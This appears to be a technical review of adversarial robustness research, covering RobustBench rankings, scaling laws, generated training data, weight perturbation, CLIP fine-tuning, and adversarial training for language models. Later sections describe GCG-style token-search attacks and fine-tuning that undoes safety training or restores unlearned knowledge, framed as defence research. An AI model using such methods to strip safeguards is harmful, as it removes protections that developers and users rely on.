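*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. It excludes defences that use randomness, run an optimisation loop for each prediction or have zero gradients, because these often only hinder gradient-based attacks.

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was a WideResNet-94-16 with 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.7% clean accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.0% robust accuracy on the same list. The top entry seems not to have changed since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same network first, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no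 CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024.

Bunzel ranks a different network, MeanSparse, first because its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.3%. MeanSparse adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained model. An attack adapted to that operation cuts MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the original model's. The operation apparently weakened AutoAttack without making the model more robust.

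Bartoldson and colleagues' leading recipe follows *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which produced the fifth-place network. They use the TRADES loss, PGD-10, SGD with momentum, slightly softened labels, smooth SiLU units, a cosine learning-rate cycle and weight averaging with a decay rate of 0.995. They list neither weight perturbation nor an input-gradient penalty.

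Weight averaging may do very little in this recipe. With a decay rate of 0.995, the average covers about the last 200 updates, while one pass through the leader's 300 million generated images takes about 146,000 updates at a batch size of 2,048. If the cosine cycle ends with a learning rate near zero, the weights barely change during the last 200 updates, so the averaged network is almost identical to the current one.

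On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the top entry in RobustBench's 2025 table was a Swin-L transformer trained with MIMIR, with 59.7% robust accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' input-gradient penalty reached 53.8% with the same architecture. With the smaller Swin-B, the penalty reached 51.6% and MIMIR 55.9%, so the gap grew from 4.3 to 5.9 points with the larger model. The two methods differ in more than the penalty, so it may not explain the whole gap.

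*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a much higher figure that is not in this table. A model with one billion parameters, trained on one billion images, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy was also about 14 points higher under ℓ2 attacks and about 13 points higher under ℓ1 attacks than that of the previous best models trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

Robustness still reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found average gaps of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The comparisons did not match training data. Many of the robust CIFAR-10 models were trained on extra images that the ordinary ones lacked, so adversarial training itself could reduce clean accuracy by more than the measured gap.

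### What generated images add

Researchers make extra training data with a diffusion model, which is trained to turn random noise into realistic images. In the 2023 recipe, the model generated five million images, and an ordinary classifier scored them. The researchers kept the top-scoring fifth for each class, one million in total. Each epoch then used 15,000 original images and 35,000 generated ones.

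Over 400 epochs, the network trains on each original image about 120 times and each generated image about 14 times. In an ordinary 200-epoch run, it trains on every image 200 times. Bartoldson and colleagues generated so many images for their scaling experiments that the networks trained on almost every one only once. Memorising images can't improve a network's score on later batches if those images never reappear, so the usual gap between training and test accuracy is unlikely to develop.

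The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sizes of wide ResNet. The first row for WideResNet-28-10 comes from Rebuffi and colleagues, and the other rows come from RobustBench.

| Extra training images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 57.1% |
| 1 million generated | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| 100 million generated | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| 20 million (28-10) or 50 million (70-16), newer generator | 67.3% | 70.7% |

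In these results, the quality of the images matters more than their number. The newer generator gave about four points more than the older one, with at most half as many images. The larger network is about three points more robust in every row. These entries come from several papers whose recipes differ in other ways, so the table doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data. The differences are still much larger than the one to three points that most changes to the loss or the optimiser have achieved.

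A new loss function adds little at this scale. With 20 million generated images, the smaller network scored 67.7% using the decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss, a modified form of the divergence in TRADES, and 67.3% using the 2023 recipe.

### Do averaging and weight perturbation still help?

The benefit of averaging doesn't depend on robust overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a wide ResNet with 500,000 extra photographs, which eliminated the late decline in robust accuracy, and averaging still raised the network's accuracy. RobustBench has a similar pair of entries from one 2021 paper, both trained with extra data. Robust accuracy is 61.6% without an exponential moving average and 62.5% with one, while clean accuracy is 90.6% without and 91.2% with.

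This makes sense if averaging mainly removes the noise that SGD leaves in the weights, since more data doesn't remove that noise. A learning rate that falls smoothly to zero also removes it, so averaging should help most after a stepwise schedule, which ends at a higher rate, and least in the leading recipe.

AWP's benefit shrinks more with extra data. In the original tests, it added three points to TRADES but only about half a point to a method that used 500,000 extra photographs. In Wang, Ding and colleagues' transformer experiments, which used one million generated images, its average gain was 0.2 points.

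We would expect this from AWP's results on the ordinary dataset, where most of its advantage came from preventing the late decline. But none of these comparisons uses more than a million extra images, and the transformers started from pre-trained weights. The leading recipe omits AWP, but that doesn't show that AWP fails there. The clearest test would be to add AWP to the recipe with 20 million images and change nothing else.

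The contribution of the learning-rate schedule is even less certain, because RobustBench doesn't record schedules. Bartoldson and colleagues searched for the best starting rate at each dataset size and chose 0.3 for up to 10 million images, 0.2 for up to 200 million and 0.1 for 300 million. A low rate can let the network memorise false patterns in the ordinary dataset, but that risk is smaller with a constant supply of new images.

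### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They used seven sets of images that differed in quality, which they measured by FID, a score that is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. They then fitted the formula

loss = A/N^p + B(1 + FID)^r / D^q + E(1 + FID)^s

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third remains however large both become, and only better images reduce it.

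In a separate fit, they estimated how best to divide computation between the network and the data. If computation increases tenfold and the images are high-quality, the network should be about 3.6 times as large and the dataset 2.7 times as large. With the worst images, the network should be 5.4 times as large and the dataset only 1.9 times, because additional poor images help less.

This analysis showed that the earlier leading model had been trained inefficiently. Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robust accuracy with 20% less training computation. With as much computation as the earlier model used, they beat it by about one point with a network a third of the size. Their model with 73.7% robust accuracy beat it by about three points but took more computation to train.

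The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the leading model used. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which all used TRADES, wide ResNets and PGD-10. The constant E could be lower for a different training method, so the plateau is not a proven limit on robustness in general.

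Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the attacked images that fooled their best model. They estimate that people would classify about 90% of all attacked images correctly, because roughly 10% no longer look like their original label. Those images aren't adversarial examples in the intended sense. The human study was small, and the share of such images may depend on the network under attack. If the estimate is right, though, a model with robust accuracy near 100% at 8/255 would have to give some images labels that people reject.

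*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* derives similar scaling laws and observes that the best models are often very large ones that industrial labs train with large computing budgets. The smoothing methods still matter to anyone with little compute or no good image generator, and most of their successes came in that setting.

### Fine-tuning a vision-language model

CLIP learns from images paired with captions. To classify an image, it compares the image's features with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. This lets it recognise classes it has never trained on, but an attack can change its prediction by altering the pixels. Adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP more robust but usually makes it much less accurate on clean images.

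Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, tried to avoid that loss with a method called GRACE. It freezes CLIP's original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix W:

W + BA

This is called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). B and A are narrow matrices, so together they have far fewer entries than W. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 entries, while B and A for a rank-64 correction have 98,304 in total.

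GRACE then adds a form of AWP. It attacks the images with PGD-10 at a budget of 4/255 and searches for a further low-rank change to the weights that raises the loss on the attacked images. Curvature in CLIP varies more than tenfold between layers, so GRACE estimates each layer's curvature from its squared gradients. It gives the sharpest layers a weight change of up to rank 4 and flat layers little or none. The final update lowers the clean loss and the loss under both kinds of attack.

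A last penalty measures the volume of the three-dimensional box spanned by three feature vectors for each image: those of the clean image, the attacked image, and the clean image when the network's weights are shifted. Chopra and colleagues intend this to keep the vectors close together, but a small volume doesn't guarantee that. If shifting the weights leaves the clean image's features unchanged, two of the vectors coincide and the volume is zero, however far the attack moves the third.

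The table gives accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32 after fine-tuning on ImageNet. TeCoA and PMG-AFT are earlier adversarial methods, and PMG-AFT also keeps the model close to its original version. The accuracy on shifted images is an average over three variants of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Shifted, clean | Shifted, attacked |
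|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0.0% | 55.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 0.0% | 56.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 52.5% | 24.4% | 37.2% | 17.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2% | 26.8% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 25.4% | 54.4% | 20.6% |

GRACE is slightly less robust than PMG-AFT on ImageNet but 16 points more accurate on clean images. With the larger ViT-B/16, GRACE reached 82.3% accuracy on clean images and 32.4% under attack, compared with 68.5% and 33.6% for PMG-AFT. Its clean accuracy was one point higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, which is surprising because adversarial training usually loses a lot of clean accuracy. These robustness figures come from only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, its version of PGD that uses cross-entropy, and the full set could lower them.

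It is hard to tell how much the weight perturbation contributes. Chopra and colleagues test the parts separately using an "average adversarial" score, a quarter of which is clean accuracy on naturally difficult photographs. The original CLIP therefore scores 8.8 despite having no robustness to the attack. Adding both the weight perturbation and the attacked images to ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raises the score from 8.2 to 22.2, but TeCoA with LoRA scores 22.5 without weight perturbation.

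Choosing the layers by curvature seems to matter, because the same form of weight perturbation scored only 17.2 without it. GRACE's main benefit may be better clean accuracy at a similar level of robustness, since TeCoA with LoRA reached only 60.0% on clean ImageNet images. Flatness by itself explains little of the difference. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was about half as large after TeCoA as after ordinary fine-tuning, and GRACE reduced it by only about another tenth.

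### Why text needs a different attack

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to fill ten positions. PGD can't search these directly because it relies on small changes, such as changing a pixel value by 1/255, and there is nothing between one token and the next.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss does have a gradient with respect to those numbers. If a replacement changes the embedding from e to e′, the loss changes by approximately

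(e′ − e) · ∇L

An attack can use this estimate to pick promising replacements, run the model on them and keep the best. The estimate is reliable only if the loss is nearly linear between the two embeddings, which may be far apart. Each step therefore needs many trial runs, which makes adversarial training on text slow.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation this takes for Pythia language models of different sizes, which classified messages as spam or not. Training alternated between searching for adversarial messages and learning from them, and the attacks grew from 8 to 64 iterations. The goal was to reduce the success rate of GCG, an attack of the kind just described, to below 10% at 128 iterations.

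The computation needed grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much (95% interval 2.6 to 6). Pretraining computation grows faster than this, so the defence's share of the total fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. When training used a weaker attack that replaced tokens at random, no model reached the goal. Single-step training on images can fail in the same way.

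*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that larger language models are not consistently more robust. The spam results come from one narrow task, so we can't use them to predict how well adversarial training would work for a chatbot, which can give harmful answers in many ways.

### Attacking the embeddings or activations

One way to avoid the slow search is to attack the embeddings directly. If e(x) is the list of embeddings for a text x, training minimises the average of

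max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(e(x) + δ), y)

This is the same problem as for images, so PGD works here too. The attack can also change the activations, the numbers that a later layer outputs. That takes less computation because the search does not have to rerun the earlier layers.

Choosing ε is difficult. Suppose the embeddings of "good", "great" and "bad" are (1, 0), (0.9, 0.2) and (−1, 0). A budget of ε = 0.3 covers a change from "good" to "great", which are 0.22 apart, but not from "good" to "bad". It also covers many points that match no word, so some of the training may go toward resisting inputs that nobody can type. Changing embeddings also doesn't cover attacks that add words. It is even harder to tell which texts a budget in activation space covers.

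If the embeddings are trainable, the model can also weaken the attack by enlarging all of them and shrinking the next layer's weights to match. Setting the attack's budget relative to the size of the embeddings, as AWP does for weights, avoids this.

AWP itself needs no change for text because it shifts the weights, not the input. Its one extra gradient would add relatively little computation to a token search that already runs the model many times. But it is unclear whether AWP would help language models, because its largest gains came from preventing robust overfitting over hundreds of passes through a small dataset, and language models may not overfit in that way.

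### Protecting against changes to the weights

Anyone who can download a language model can also fine-tune it, which may undo its safety training or restore knowledge that the developer tried to remove through unlearning. The attacker changes the model's weights and can use ordinary prompts.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) suits this problem more directly than it suits adversarial images. In AWP, the weight shift is only an aid to training, and nobody shifts the weights of the finished classifier. Here, the shift stands for a real attack. Fan and colleagues proposed using SAM for unlearning in 2025. In its basic form, the idea is to minimise

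max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + v) + λ · L(θ)

F is low when the model can't produce the removed knowledge, L is the ordinary loss on abilities the model should keep, and λ balances the two. To protect safety training, F would instead measure how often the model fails to refuse harmful requests. If training could make F low everywhere within the radius ρ, no fine-tuning that stayed within that radius could restore the knowledge or undo the safety training.

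Fine-tuning can leave that region. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so 100 steps at a rate of 0.00001 could change each weight by up to 0.001. For seven billion weights, the total distance could reach about 84, compared with SAM's usual radius of 0.05. The actual distance is shorter because steps partly cancel out. But Chopra and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning moved CLIP's weights by 38% of the weight vector's length, whereas AWP worked best with shifts of 0.1% to 0.5%. A small radius could still slow an attacker, since SAM trains against the worst direction and fine-tuning may move in another, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a long fine-tuning run.

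Tests of this defence can also mislead, much as gradient masking does. A model might resist fine-tuning at one learning rate because its gradients are small, but fail to resist it at a higher rate or with another optimiser. A fair test therefore has to vary the learning rate, optimiser, data and number of steps.

Resistance to fine-tuning is weak evidence of resistance to adversarial prompts, and vice versa. On image classifiers, SAM by itself protected mainly against very small input changes. A language model needs two separate tests, one with altered prompts and fixed weights, and one with ordinary prompts after fine-tuning.
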